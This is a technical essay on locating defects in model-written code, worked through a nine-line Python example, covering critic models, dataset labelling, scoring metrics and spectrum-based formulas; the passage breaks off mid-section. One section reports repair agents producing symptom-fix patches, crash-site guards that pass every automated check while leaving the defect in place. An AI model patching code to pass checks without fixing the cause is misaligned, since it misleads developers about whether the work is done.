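# Fault localization for line-level critiques of model-written code

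## The faulty line and the line where the test fails

Fault localization is the part of debugging in which a person or tool traces a program's failure back to the lines that caused it. Software engineers have studied it for more than two decades, mostly on code that people wrote. Language models now write a good deal of code too, and developers check it much as they check their own, by running tests. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but it often doesn't show where the problem is.

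The everyday word "bug" covers several things that need separate names. The *defect* is the incorrect code that causes the problem (research papers also call it a "fault" or "bug"). A *failure* is a wrong result that somebody can observe: a wrong output, an exception (an error that stops a running program), or a timeout. The *symptom line* is the line where the failure becomes visible, which may be the defect itself or a correct line that runs later.

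### Nine lines and five tests

Suppose the task is to return the mean price of the orders that customers did not refund, and the task guarantees at least one such order. Each order is a pair, a price and a flag, with F for a paid order and T for a refunded one. A language model answers with this Python function:

```
1  def average_paid(orders):
2      total, count = 0, 0
3      for price, refunded in orders:
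4          if refunded:
5              count -= 1
6          else:
7              total += price
8              count += 1
9      return total / count
```

Line 5 is faulty. It subtracts one from `count` when an order is refunded, but a refund should not change `count`. Every other line is correct, including line 9.

| Test | Orders | `count` at line 9 (correct value) | Result | Expected | Outcome |
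|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10,F) | 1 (1) | 10 | 10 | passes |
| B | (10,F), (30,F) | 2 (2) | 20 | 20 | passes |
| C | (0,F), (0,F), (5,T) | 1 (2) | 0 | 0 | passes |
| D | (10,F), (20,T) | 0 (1) | division by zero | 10 | fails |
| E | (10,F), (20,F), (30,T) | 1 (2) | 30 | 15 | fails |

In test D, the first order brings `total` to 10 and `count` to 1. The second order carries the refund flag, so line 5 runs and `count` drops to 0 when it should have stayed at 1. Python raises an exception only after the loop ends, when line 9 divides 10 by 0, so the symptom is on line 9 although the defect is on line 5. Test E runs the same subtraction, but `count` ends at 1, so the division succeeds and the function returns 30. The failure appears only when the test compares 30 with the expected 15.

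Testing researchers split this chain into three conditions that must all hold before anyone observes a failure: execution reaches the defect, the program's state becomes incorrect right after it, and the incorrect state propagates to some output (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, 2018). D and E meet all three. A and B contain no refunded order, so they never reach line 5 and provide no information about it.

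Test C executes the defect in line 5 and still passes, which is called *coincidental correctness*. `count` ends at 1 instead of 2, but both paid orders cost nothing, and 0 divided by 1 equals 0 divided by 2. Abou Assi and colleagues call this variety strong, because the program's state did go wrong. In the weak variety, the defect runs but the state stays correct. Their example is a function for the median of three numbers in which one line assigns `y` where it should assign `x`. On the input 3, 3, 5 the two variables are equal, so the mistake changes nothing. Line 5 of `average_paid` allows only the strong variety, since subtracting 1 always changes `count`.

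Any method that compares passing with failing runs will treat C as evidence that line 5 is fine, so it matters how often this happens. The measurements look contradictory at first. Abou Assi and colleagues added checks to 395 real defects in Defects4J, a standard collection of bugs from Java projects, and counted 38.1 times as many strong coincidentally correct tests as failing tests, and 60.5 times as many weak ones. In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) took 386 defects from the same collection, generated inputs with a goal of 1,000 executions of each, and compared the variables of the faulty and the fixed methods. The rate at which a wrong state disappeared before anyone could observe it was 0% when they called the faulty method directly, and 11.4% when they ran a whole JavaScript compiler on real files, with 132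 of the defects.

Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Abou Assi and colleagues used the projects' own test suites, in which one test may run many methods, and found coincidental correctness far more prevalent in the tests that did so. They also checked where the wrong state disappeared in two other programs, and every time it disappeared after execution had left the faulty function. So a wrong value seems to need to pass through more code before it disappears, and cases like C are probably uncommon in a short function that a test calls directly. But *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives one example, a softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The faulty version adds the largest input to every number instead of subtracting it. Softmax gives the same answer when all its inputs shift by the same amount, so small inputs pass, and only large ones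 overflow and produce a meaningless result at the final division.

A test supplies an input and a check on the outcome, called an *oracle*. Jahangirova and colleagues point out that an oracle outside the function can check only what the function returns or visibly changes. It cannot observe `count` going from 1 to 0, so its result applies to the program as a whole. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs and a training procedure rewards the ones that pass. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) describes how every token of a long program then receives the same credit or blame, even if a single branch condition caused the failure.

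### Critics, and two critiques of test D

One response is to train a second model, called a *critic*, to write critiques of the first model's output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic built at OpenAI. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is a function that should open files only inside one directory, and it checks this by testing whether the file's path begins with the directory's path. The critic quotes the check and comments that a symbolic link or a similarly named directory would get around it.

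OpenAI wanted such comments to help the people who grade model output. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic to help a generator model revise its program successfully. In either case, a line-level critique can point to the wrong place or make a false claim about that place. McAleese and colleagues report that critics also invent bugs, which could lead a human reviewer to make mistakes.

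Now take two critiques of `average_paid` after test D has failed:

- "Line 9 divides by zero, add a guard."
- "Line 5 subtracts refunded orders from the count."

The critique of line 9 correctly identifies a division by zero, but following its advice removes the exception without fixing either failing test. If the generator inserts `if count == 0: return 0` just before line 9, test D returns 0 instead of 10. Test E still returns 30 instead of 15, because `count` is 1 and the guard doesn't apply. If test D had a second refunded order, `count` would be -1, so the guard wouldn't apply there either, and the function would return a mean price of -10. The critique of line 5 leads to a fix that works. If the generator replaces the subtraction with `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement, D returns 10, E returns 15, and A, B and C still pass.

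This is why a training target that names only the symptom is bad. If developers reward a critic for the line 9 comment, they reward it for repeating the error message on a line that needed no change. The critic can get that reward without working out what `count` should have been.

Current critics do have targets of roughly this kind. Cao and He train theirs partly to predict the failure type shown in the execution trace, from a list of seven: syntax, import or API, type, assertion, timeout, runtime exception, and unknown. On `average_paid`, test D would presumably give "runtime exception" and test E "assertion", so the same defect would get two labels, neither of which points to line 5. The label still has some value. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, their method raised the average score on six programming benchmarks from 44.9% to 48.3% over the same style of training without a critic,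 and they credit the diagnosis term with part of the gain. None of their eight baselines trains a critic on the location of the defect, so the comparison cannot show how much a better diagnosis would add. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics for coding agents that name the category of failure and suggest another class of approach, without dictating code. This is sensible when an agent has picked the wrong approach, but the approach in `average_paid` is right and only one line is wrong.

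### Guards that pass the tests

Test D catches the guard because it checks for the value 10. Many real checks are weaker. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, ran two repair agents, their own Kumushi and OpenAI's Codex, on 178 security vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They kept the 305 patches that passed every automatic check: stopping the original crash, passing the project's test suite, and withstanding 12 hours of fuzzing, in which a tool mutates the crashing input to look for further crashes. Graduate students with security research experience then examined the patches, three raters to each, and judged 57 of them (about 19%) to be symptom fixes, which prevent or reduce the crash but leave the underlying defect in place. The most common kind was the crash-site guard, with 20 patches. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance,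 was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57 for Codex patches and 0.62 for Kumushi's), so the exact share of symptom fixes is uncertain.

One of their cases closely resembles the choice between line 9 and line 5. A library for sound files wrote past the end of a buffer while decoding a malformed file. The write happened in the decoding loop, but the defect was in the setup code, which had accepted an impossible block size. Codex stated the correct condition on the block size at one point in its reasoning, but after reading more of the surrounding code it dropped most of that condition and put bounds checks around the writes in the loop. Kumushi's patch made the setup code reject the malformed file.

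The same thing can happen to `average_paid`. If tests D and E are replaced with a single replay of D that checks only whether the program still crashes, the guard on line 9 passes that test as well as A, B and C.

Other studies of model-written repairs describe the same pattern. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025), which covers Java code that may use a missing value, finds that its baseline methods appear to have an advantage because they add guard conditions and explicit throw statements that silence the error without fixing its cause. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) lists unneeded guard branches and incorrect localization of the cause among the typical errors in such repairs, and concludes that the main difficulty is identifying the root cause and turning it into a suitable repair.

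A guard is sometimes the right fix. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) discusses Lang-12, a Defects4J bug where the defect is a missing check for a null or empty character array. ThinkRepair, a repair tool that relies on a language model, instead produced the explanation that an "and" should be an "or", and the model gave the same explanation for an equivalent rewrite of the program. So a critic that never asks for a guard would be no better than one that always does. In `average_paid`, the task rules out the guard because it guarantees at least one order without a refund, so `count` can never be 0 at line 9 in a correct version. Without that guarantee, a list of only refunded orders would cause a division by zero even after the repair of line 5, and someone would have to decide what the mean of no orders is.

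### The stack trace as the simplest localizer

A *localizer* is any method that takes a failing program and returns suspected lines, usually ranked by a score called *suspiciousness*. The localizer that takes the least work to use is built into the programming language. When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, which lists the chain of active functions and the line each had reached, with the most recent call nearest the error message.

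Rezaalipour and Furia (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs*, tested a formal version of it. The function that crashed gets a suspiciousness of 1, its caller gets 1/2, the caller's caller 1/3, and so on. All lines of a function share its score. On test D, every line of `average_paid` therefore scores 1, so line 5 ties with line 9. On test E, `average_paid` has already returned when the comparison of 30 with 15 fails, so the trace contains only the test's own code.

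The method took about 2 seconds per bug on 135 real bugs from 13 Python projects, while methods based on test coverage took roughly 10 minutes, but its accuracy was poor. The usual measure is Top-k accuracy, the share of programs whose faulty line is among the first k lines that the localizer returns. Top-1 was 0% and Top-10 was 13%. On bugs that cause a crash, Top-10 rose to 37% but Top-1 stayed at 0%. This is largely because the scoring rule gives every line of a function the same score, so the method can hardly rank one of them first. The rule ignores the line number in the trace, which a developer reading the trace would use.

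While assembling SemBugs, a dataset of real Python bugs with executable tests, Yang and colleagues dropped 235 of 1,044 bugs (about 23%) because a failing test crashed on the faulty line, so the trace already identified that line. This is not a general rate, because they had selected defects that lie inside a single expression and had a model write the tests. In the 809 bugs they kept, a wrong value propagates from the defect until an assertion, an exception on another line or a timeout exposes it.

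`average_paid` belongs with the 809, but the trace from test D looks just like a trace from one of the 235. Both end with an error message and a line number, so a developer who has only the trace cannot tell which kind of bug it came from.

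## Which line counts as the defect

A developer could fix `average_paid` without changing line 5, the line that looks like the defect, by making line 9 return `total / sum(1 for _, r in orders if not r)`. This counts the paid orders afresh, and all five tests would pass. If the project's history contained that fix, a dataset that takes its labels from the history would mark line 9 as the defect, and a localizer that returned line 5 would get no credit.

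Every accuracy figure for a localizer and every label a critic learns from depends on which line counts as the defect. Three definitions are common: the lines the accepted fix changed, the first line where the program's state differs from what the programmer intended, and any line where some edit would make all the tests pass.

### Five repairs of one function

Each of these repairs makes `average_paid` return the correct mean for every list of orders the task allows, so no further test could rule any of them out.

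| Repair | Lines changed |
|---|---|
| Replace the subtraction with `pass` | 5 |
| Write `if not refunded:` on line 4 and delete lines 5 and 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Start `count` at the number of refunded orders, so that the subtractions cancel out | 2 |
| Loop over the paid orders only, so that line 5 never runs | 3 |
| Divide by a new count of the paid orders | 9 |

If the changed lines count as the defect, a program can compute the label from a diff, the line-by-line comparison of two versions. This is a big advantage, but the label then depends on the taste of whoever wrote the fix. The second repair is probably the tidiest, yet it marks line 4, where the condition was never wrong. A reviewer would object to the last three repairs because they work around a senseless subtraction instead of removing it, but that objection is about readability, which the tests cannot check.

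The first wrong state gives line 5 on every test that reaches the defect, which matches what most people mean by "defect". But identifying that state requires knowing what `count` should be at each step, and the task description specifies only the return value. A reader infers the rest from the variable's name and the division on line 9. A tool could instead run a correct version alongside the faulty one and compare their variables, but the answer would again depend on the choice of fix. If the correct version uses the new line 9, `count` is 0 in both versions at the end of test D's loop, and the first difference is the result of line 9.

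The third definition, any line where an edit makes all tests pass, includes at least lines 2, 3, 5 and 9. Without some limit on the edit, it includes far more. A developer could replace any line that every test executes before the function goes wrong, such as line 2, with a single `return` statement that computes the whole answer. So the definition is useful only with a rule about which edits count.

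Even a narrow rule leaves several candidates. Yang and colleagues' localizer, SemLoc, has a language model rewrite one statement at the line it ranks as most suspicious, then reruns the tests. When that line was not the labelled one, the rewrite still passed every test in 19.9% of runs. This produced 366 "wrong" lines with a passing patch, 55.5% of them within one line of the label. Some of these patches may only fit the tests, but others may be real repairs in another place, like the new line 9. Yang and colleagues also note that a patch can often compensate for the fault at the definition of a variable that receives the faulty value.

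The first wrong state seems the best of the three definitions for judging a critique, because a critique is a claim about the code's behavior. For example, "Line 5 subtracts refunded orders from the count" is true whichever repair the developer chooses. This definition also takes the most work to apply, which helps explain why most datasets use diffs.

### Defects without a line of their own

Suppose the model had left out line 8, so that `count` never increased. Every remaining line except line 5 would be correct, and fixing the omission would mean adding a line that has no number in the faulty program. Whoever builds the dataset would have to label a neighboring line, label the enclosing loop, or drop the program.

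Smaller omissions can be assigned to an existing line. In `keepCallout`, a function from SemBugs that handles chart tooltips, the guard on line 2 doesn't check whether a tooltip exists, and the failing test crashes on line 5. The developer added the missing check to the condition on line 2, so line 2 is the label. If the developer had written the check as a separate `if` statement, the diff would have contained only new lines. SemBugs would have excluded the bug, because it includes only fixes that leave the types of statement in the function unchanged.

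Other defects spread over several lines, and a grader must decide whether finding one of those lines is enough. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Xiao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports both exact match, which requires the returned set of lines to equal the labelled set, and measures that give partial credit. These are precision, the share of returned lines that are in the labelled set, and recall, the share of labelled lines that the model returned. The tidy repair of `average_paid` labels lines 4, 5 and 6, so a localizer that returns only line 5 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, and it fails the exact match.

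The two rules give quite different pictures of the same answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, received Defects4J source files together with their bug reports. It returned exactly the labelled set in 17.9% of calls, while its precision averaged 40.9% and its recall 32.6%. Multi-line labels aren't a corner case either: 231 of the 429 faulty files had more than one labelled line. The estimated chance that at least one of ten calls returned the exact set was 46.1% for files with one labelled line, 11.2% for two, 4.8% for three, and zero for four or more. Part of that fall comes from the rule itself, since each additional line is another chance to miss. (Xiao and colleagues also report a "Top@5", but it counts the first five repeated calls to a model, so it isn't comparable with Top-5 accuracy on a ranked list.)

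Choosing the defective line is harder still when the whole algorithm is wrong. *FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The task starts with several bags of stones, and the whole contents of a bag can be moved into another. The program must count the possible results of combining the bag sizes with XOR, a bitwise operation. The model's program uses a standard method for counting the XOR values of subsets. That method solves a different problem, so every line of it could be correct in another program and still be useless here.

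In another example from Yao and colleagues, the label depends on which correct algorithm the reader has in mind. Each food supplies one of three vitamins and contains some calories, and the program must choose foods within a calorie budget so that the smallest vitamin total is as large as possible. The model's program builds a table with one row per vitamin, holding the most of that vitamin obtainable for each number of calories. It then takes the minimum of the three rows at the same calorie count, which in effect uses the full budget three times. FLARE, a system that flags suspicious lines for a model to revise, ranked the line that creates the table as the most suspicious, and Yao and colleagues agree that the table's design is the root cause.

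But the table is correct. Each food supplies only one vitamin, so a correct program can keep all three rows and change only the final loop to pick three calorie amounts that total no more than the budget. A reviewer who has that repair in mind will place the defect near the end of the program, while one who has a redesign in mind will place it near the top.

Such cases may be common among the failures that remain after repair. One of the FLARE authors sorted 418 programs that were still wrong after the system tried to fix them. The model could not do the reasoning or make the algorithm change the task needed in 253 programs, had misread the task in 88, and had lost track of state over a long stretch of code in 77. This sample leaves out programs that were easy to fix, so it overstates how often a new failure has no clear defective line.

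### How datasets set the label

SemBugs takes its labels from diffs, which need a lot of cleaning. Yang and colleagues started with 966,985 Python changes that an earlier project had collected as bug fixes, partly from commit messages. They kept only 13 kinds of change to an expression, such as correcting a wrong operator, a wrong number or an overly broad condition, and only where the faulty location was unambiguous. After sampling and the check on statement types, 2,355 candidates remained.

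A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged whether each change repaired a defect whose correct behavior a reader could work out from the code. Together with two mechanical checks, this step removed 982 candidates, or 42%:

| Reason for removal | Candidates |
|---|---|
| The requirements had changed | 324 |
| Text, formatting or refactoring only | 310 |
| The code had to adapt to an external change | 191 |
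| A real defect, but nobody could infer the fix from the code | 157 |

Even after several filters, about four in ten "bug fixes" did not mark a defect that a localizer could reasonably find. A critic trained on the unfiltered diffs would learn to criticize code that was correct when it was written.

Running the programs cannot replace this judgment. Yang and colleagues kept a program only if the fixed version passed every test and the faulty one failed at least one and passed at least three. But the coding agent that wrote the tests saw only the fixed version. If developers had changed a default value just because they preferred a new one, the old version would fail those tests too. Excluding changed requirements therefore depends on the judge. The final 809 programs suit line-level scoring very well, partly because the filters removed cases where the label is hard to define, such as missing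 statements and restructured code.

Model-written code usually has no later fix to compare it with. *Collu-Bench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 13,234 faulty outputs from 11 language models, on tasks that ask for new code or for a repair. To get correct solutions for the simpler tasks, the researchers had nine models write 100 programs each per problem and kept every program that passed the tests. They renamed variables to v1, v2 and so on, so that naming would not matter, and found where the faulty program first differed from each correct solution. The label is the latest of these positions. In their example, a program contains `x < y` where a correct one has `a > b`, and the label is the `<`.

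For `average_paid`, the result depends on which correct solutions the models happen to write:

- If one matches it up to line 5 and then has `pass`, the label is on line 5.
- If the closest one begins its test with `if not refunded`, the label is on line 4.
- If all of them set `total` and `count` to zero on separate lines, the first mismatch is the comma on line 2, which is harmless.

Collecting more solutions helps with the comma, because the rule takes the latest mismatch, so extra solutions can only move the label later. But they can also move it past the defect. If a single sampled solution kept the subtraction and recounted the paid orders on line 9, the label would move to line 9. Models will seldom write that program, but the rule measures how far a faulty program overlaps with a known correct one, and that overlap may not end where the logic went wrong. Omissions have the same problem,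 because the first mismatch is the token after the gap, which may be correct.

Running tests is resource-intensive for the repair tasks from Defects4J and SWE-bench (a collection of bugs from Python projects on GitHub), so Jiang and colleagues did not sample for these tasks. They compared each output only with the developer's fix and with any passing fix from the models' single attempts, and they included only tasks whose fixes were in one continuous block. *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation* (Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues, 2026) also uses a diff-based pipeline to label faulty lines in model-written code.

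Yao and colleagues trained FLARE's localizer on Collu-Bench labels but also tested it on hand-made labels. For 100 failed LiveCodeBench programs, one author read the task, the program and the observed failure, without seeing any localizer's output, and marked "the first line containing the faulty logic". A human annotator can ignore a harmless comma. But because only one person labelled the programs, the test doesn't show how often a second annotator would have chosen a different line, and the vitamin problem suggests that this would happen. In Top-1 accuracy, FLARE was right on 67 programs and the next-best method on 63, so relabelling a handful of programs could erase its lead.

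The same localizer reached 93% on 300 held-out Collu-Bench programs. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the held-out programs resembling the training data. Some of it may also arise because the localizer learned Collu-Bench's labelling rule and the hand labels follow a different one.

Researchers can avoid much of this by creating the defect themselves. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to LeetCode programming problems and changed one expression on one line, for instance replacing a minus with a plus. They recorded the line and confirmed, for each of the rewritten versions described below, that restoring the original expression made all the tests pass. The origin of the defect is therefore known, although a repair may still be possible elsewhere. This method produces only defects that have a line, so the study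 cannot measure performance on omissions or wrong algorithms.

### Scoring the answer

Once each program has a label, scoring starts from the rank the localizer gave the labelled line. Top-k accuracy (Acc@k in some papers) measures only whether that rank is k or better, so all ranks beyond k score the same. It is also of little use when programs are short, because any complete ranking of the nine lines of `average_paid` succeeds at Top-10.

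The EXAM score divides the faulty line's rank by the number of lines in the program. It gives the share of the code that somebody working down the list would read to reach the faulty line, including that line, so lower is better. If line 5 of the nine-line `average_paid` has rank 2, the score is 2/9, or about 0.22. A faulty line at rank 20 in a 2,000-line file scores 0.01, although the reader has to go through ten times as many lines. EXAM can therefore make a localizer look better just because the programs are longer. Top-1 is more relevant for a critic that comments on one place.

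Both measures need a rule for ties. On test D, the stack-trace method ties all nine lines of `average_paid`. If tied lines get the best rank in their group, line 5 ranks first and counts as a Top-1 success. If they get the average rank, line 5 ranks fifth and counts as a success only from Top-5 on. If they get the worst rank, it ranks ninth. The EXAM score for the same output therefore ranges from 0.11 to 1, depending on the rule. Yang and colleagues use the worst rank so that a method cannot gain from ties. This is sensible, but it penalizes methods that produce large tied groups much more than a language model that returns an ordered list.

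A grader must also decide how close an answer has to be to the defect. Daxerer and colleagues measured the effect of this choice while testing whether models could still find defects after a program was automatically rewritten without changing its behavior. In one example, the faulty statement was `ans = max(ans, v + mi)`, where the plus should be a minus. The rewritten program computes `v + mi` on one line, takes the maximum on the next and assigns it to `ans` on a third. Rewriting split the faulty statement like this in 47% of cases. Statement-level grading accepts any of the three lines, while line-level grading accepts only the one with the plus.

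| Accuracy on rewritten programs, without tools | Statement-level | Line-level |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 (OpenAI) | 96.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 (open model) | 97.9% | 96.4% |

The gap between the two models grows from 1.2 points to 7. The apparent harm from rewriting changes even more. Luna 6 scored 98.2% on the original programs, so its loss is 1.5 points under one rule and 8.8 under the other.

Daxerer and colleagues tested which rule was fairer by auditing 135 answers that only statement-level grading had accepted. A language model helped with the audit, and an author verified the results. The written explanation identified the real defect in 133 of these answers, and in 59 of 60 answers that named the exact line. Requiring the exact line therefore mostly penalized correct diagnoses here. Accepting any line of the statement is safe in this study because the researchers tracked the statement's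 pieces through the rewriting. Accepting any line within a fixed distance of the label would be riskier. In `average_paid`, a tolerance of one line would accept line 4, where the condition is correct.

The wording of the prompt can also make the target ambiguous. Daxerer and colleagues asked for the "most likely affected line" and acknowledge that a model could take this to mean a later line where the fault appears. On test D, line 5 causes the fault and line 9 is affected, so a model could reasonably answer line 9 and get no credit.

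## Ranking lines by test coverage

The stack trace from test D points to line 9, where the program crashed, but it describes only a single failing run. The passing runs contain information too. A line that runs whenever the program fails, and seldom when it passes, is a better suspect than a line that runs every time. *Spectrum-based fault localization* turns this comparison into a score for each line, in five steps:

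1. Run every test and note whether it passes or fails.
2. Record which lines each test executes. This record is the *spectrum*.
3. For each line, count the failing tests and the passing tests that executed it.
4. Put the counts into a formula, which returns the line's suspiciousness.
5. Sort the lines by suspiciousness.

The spectrum of `average_paid` covers seven lines. Python executes line 1 when it defines the function, before any test calls it, and the `else:` on line 6 performs no operation itself.

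| Lines | A | B | C | D (fails) | E (fails) | Failing tests that ran it | Passing tests that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 3 |

The widely used Ochiai formula multiplies the total number of failing tests by the number of tests that ran the line, takes the square root, and divides the number of failing tests that ran the line by the result. Line 5 gets 2/√(2 × 3) = 2/√6 = 0.82, and each of the other six lines gets 2/√(2 × 5) = 2/√10 = 0.63, so line 5 ranks first. Line 9, where test D crashes, scores no higher than line 2, because tests A, B and C all ran it without a problem.

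Test C weakens the result because it runs the defect and still passes. Without C, line 5 would score 1.00 and the others 0.71. C doesn't change the order, because A and B skip line 5 and lower the scores of the other six lines. Even with ten tests like C, line 5 would stay ahead, 0.41 to 0.38. The order would change if a correct line ran only in D and E, because that line would score 1.00.

This risk explains why much of the research on coincidental correctness comes from people who work on coverage-based localization. Jahangirova and colleagues tabulate eight earlier studies, most of them from that field, with rates from about 5% to 78%. Half used programs from one small benchmark, and most used artificial defects, so the range is a poor guide to how many tests like C a real test suite contains.

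### What Tarantula, Ochiai and D* reward

Let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing tests that ran a line, and let N_f and N_p be the total numbers of failing and passing tests. The star in D* stands for an exponent, which is 2 here.

| Formula | Suspiciousness of a line | Line 5 | Each other line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | (f/N_f) / (f/N_f + p/N_p) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ochiai | f / √(N_f × (f + p)) | 0.82 | 0.63 |
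| D* | f² / (p + N_f − f) | 4.00 | 1.33 |

The formulas agree on `average_paid`, but they can disagree when a line accounts for only some of the failures. Take a larger program with 100 tests, of which 10 fail:

| Line | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by 1 failing test and no passing test | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Run by all 10 failing tests and 10 passing tests | 0.90 | 0.71 | 10.00 |

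Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that ran a line with the share of passing tests that did. Any line that no passing test ran gets the maximum score, even if only one of ten failing tests ran it. Ochiai also lowers the score for every failing test that skipped the line. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao (2011), in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis*, describe Ochiai as the cosine of the angle between two vectors of zeros and ones, one recording which tests ran the line and the other recording which tests failed.

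The denominator of D* counts the tests that suggest the line is not at fault, which are passing tests that ran it and failing tests that skipped it. Squaring f, the number of failing tests that ran the line, gives extra weight to lines involved in many failures. With an exponent of 1, D* becomes an older formula, Kulczynski1, which Naish and colleagues prove always gives the same ranking as Jaccard, another common choice.

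### The best formula for a single defect

If the program has exactly one defect, the second line of that table must be the better suspect. Every failing test must run the defect, so a line that nine failing tests skipped cannot be it. Naish and colleagues built a theory on this observation. Once a developer rules out every line that some failing test skipped, the remaining lines all have f = N_f, and only p can distinguish them. There is no reason to expect a defective line to run more often overall than a correct one, and its runs include all the failing tests, so it will tend to have fewer passing runs than a correct line.

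Their formula O follows this reasoning. It gives −1 to any line that a failing test skipped, and gives every other line the number of passing tests that skipped it. A smoother version, Op, is f − p/(N_p + 1). The fraction is always below 1, so Op ranks lines by f and uses p only to break ties. On `average_paid`, Op gives 1.75 to line 5 and 1.25 to the rest.

Naish and colleagues used a model program with four statements in two if-else blocks to prove that these formulas are optimal. One statement is defective but sometimes produces the right value, and the other block adds noise. They treated every possible combination of test runs as equally likely, and gave a formula full credit when the defect ranked first alone and partial credit when it tied for first. No formula can have a higher total score than O or Op.

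| Average score on the model program | 5 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| O and Op | 72.6% | 96.8% |
| Ochiai | 71.5% | 91.3% |
| Tarantula | 62.1% | 82.2% |

With five tests, about as many as a short programming task might have, Ochiai is within about a point of the optimum. The proof covers this model program, and Naish and colleagues argue that it extends to a much broader class of programs with one defect. Op also did best on two collections of C programs.

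*A Theoretical Analysis of the Risk Evaluation Formulas for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues, 2013) compares 30 formulas without assuming which runs are likely. It calls one formula better than another only if the first never does worse, whatever the program and the tests. Five of the formulas are maximal, meaning that none of the others is better. These five include O and Op but not Ochiai or Tarantula. This proof also assumes a single defect.

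### Several defects in one program

The assumption of a single defect affects which formula ranks better. Callaghan and Fischer (2023), in *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction*, counted the correct methods that ranked above the first defective one in a large collection of Java programs with injected defects. With one defect, Op ranked an average of 15.8 correct methods above it, and Ochiai 19.7. With two defects, the averages were 22.2 for Op and 12.4 for Ochiai. Naish and colleagues had pointed out that their results require only that one of the defects runs in every failing test, but two independent defects can easily break this weaker condition too.

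Suppose `average_paid` had a second defect, in line 7, which read `total += int(price)` and so dropped the cents. Tests A to E use whole prices, so their results stay the same. A sixth test, with a single paid order of 10.50, fails because the function returns 10. This test never runs line 5, so that line's Ochiai score falls to 2/√9 = 0.67. The other six lines run in all three failing tests and score 3/√18 = 0.71. Line 5 therefore drops from first place to last, and line 7 shares first place with five correct lines.

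A mislabelled test can cause the same problem. If test A timed out on a busy machine and counted as a failure, line 5 would score 0.67 and the others 0.77. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) describes an experiment with a flat five-second limit per test, in which a correct model-written solution needed about 5.1 seconds and so passed or failed depending on the machine's load.

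Callaghan and Fischer's FLITSR handles multiple defects by removing failures from the spectrum once it has a candidate explanation for them. Their example has two Java methods that classify the characters of a string, with defects on lines 6, 9 and 23 and eight failing tests. Tarantula, Ochiai and D* all rank line 12 first, although it is correct. Only three tests run line 12, and all three fail because the defect on line 9 wrongly sends the program there.

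In its first phase, FLITSR repeatedly takes the most suspicious line and removes the failing tests that ran it:

1. Line 12 scores highest, and FLITSR removes its three failing tests.
2. Lines 22 and 23 now share the top score. Exactly the same tests run both, so no formula could separate them, and FLITSR takes both and removes three more tests.
3. Line 6 comes next and accounts for one test.
4. Line 9 accounts for the last one.

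The second phase works backwards through this list and drops any line whose failing tests the later choices already explain. Line 9 also ran in the three tests that made line 12 suspicious, so this phase drops line 12. Lines 22 and 23 end up first, then line 6, then line 9. Because lines 22 and 23 tie, a developer would read half a correct line on average before finding all three defects, compared with 6.5 in Ochiai's original ranking.

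FLITSR can fail when a suspicious line runs in every test that reaches the other defects. Callaghan and Fischer call such a line a dominator. The dominator accounts for all the failures those defects cause, so FLITSR stops too early or drops the real defects in the second phase. An extension, FLITSR*, sets aside the lines it has found and repeats the whole procedure on the rest.

Short functions contain many dominators. In the version of `average_paid` with two defects, the six lines that run in every test account for all three failures. With Ochiai as the base formula, FLITSR selects these six lines and stops. Tarantula ranks line 5 first, so FLITSR selects it before the six lines, then drops it in the second phase. FLITSR* recovers line 5 in its next round and ranks it last of seven.

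The technique does much better on large programs. In programs with four injected defects, FLITSR* with Ochiai cut the average number of correct methods ranked above the median defect from 64.7 to 32.0. Callaghan and Fischer also assembled 326 versions of the Defects4J projects that each contain several real defects. The gain at the first rank depends on the base formula.

| Top-ranked statement is defective | Tarantula | Tarantula with FLITSR* | Ochiai | Ochiai with FLITSR* |
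|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 6.3% | 24.0% | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| Closure | 13.7% | 38.8% | 13.7% | 3.9% |
| Lang | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Math | 14.2% | 36.1% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
| Time | 8.5% | 56.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% |

FLITSR* improves Tarantula's first choice in all five projects, but it improves Ochiai's only in Math and makes it much worse in Closure. In Closure it still reduces the number of correct statements ranked above the first defect from about 148 to 21. That would help someone reading down the list, but not a critic that names only the first line.

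### Coverage collapse

Removing tests cannot separate two lines that always run together, and a small change of style puts the defect of `average_paid` in that position. This version has only the original defect, and it replaces the `if` block with two conditional expressions:

```
1  def average_paid(orders):
2      total, count = 0, 0
3      for price, refunded in orders:
4          total += 0 if refunded else price
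5          count += -1 if refunded else 1
6      return total / count
```

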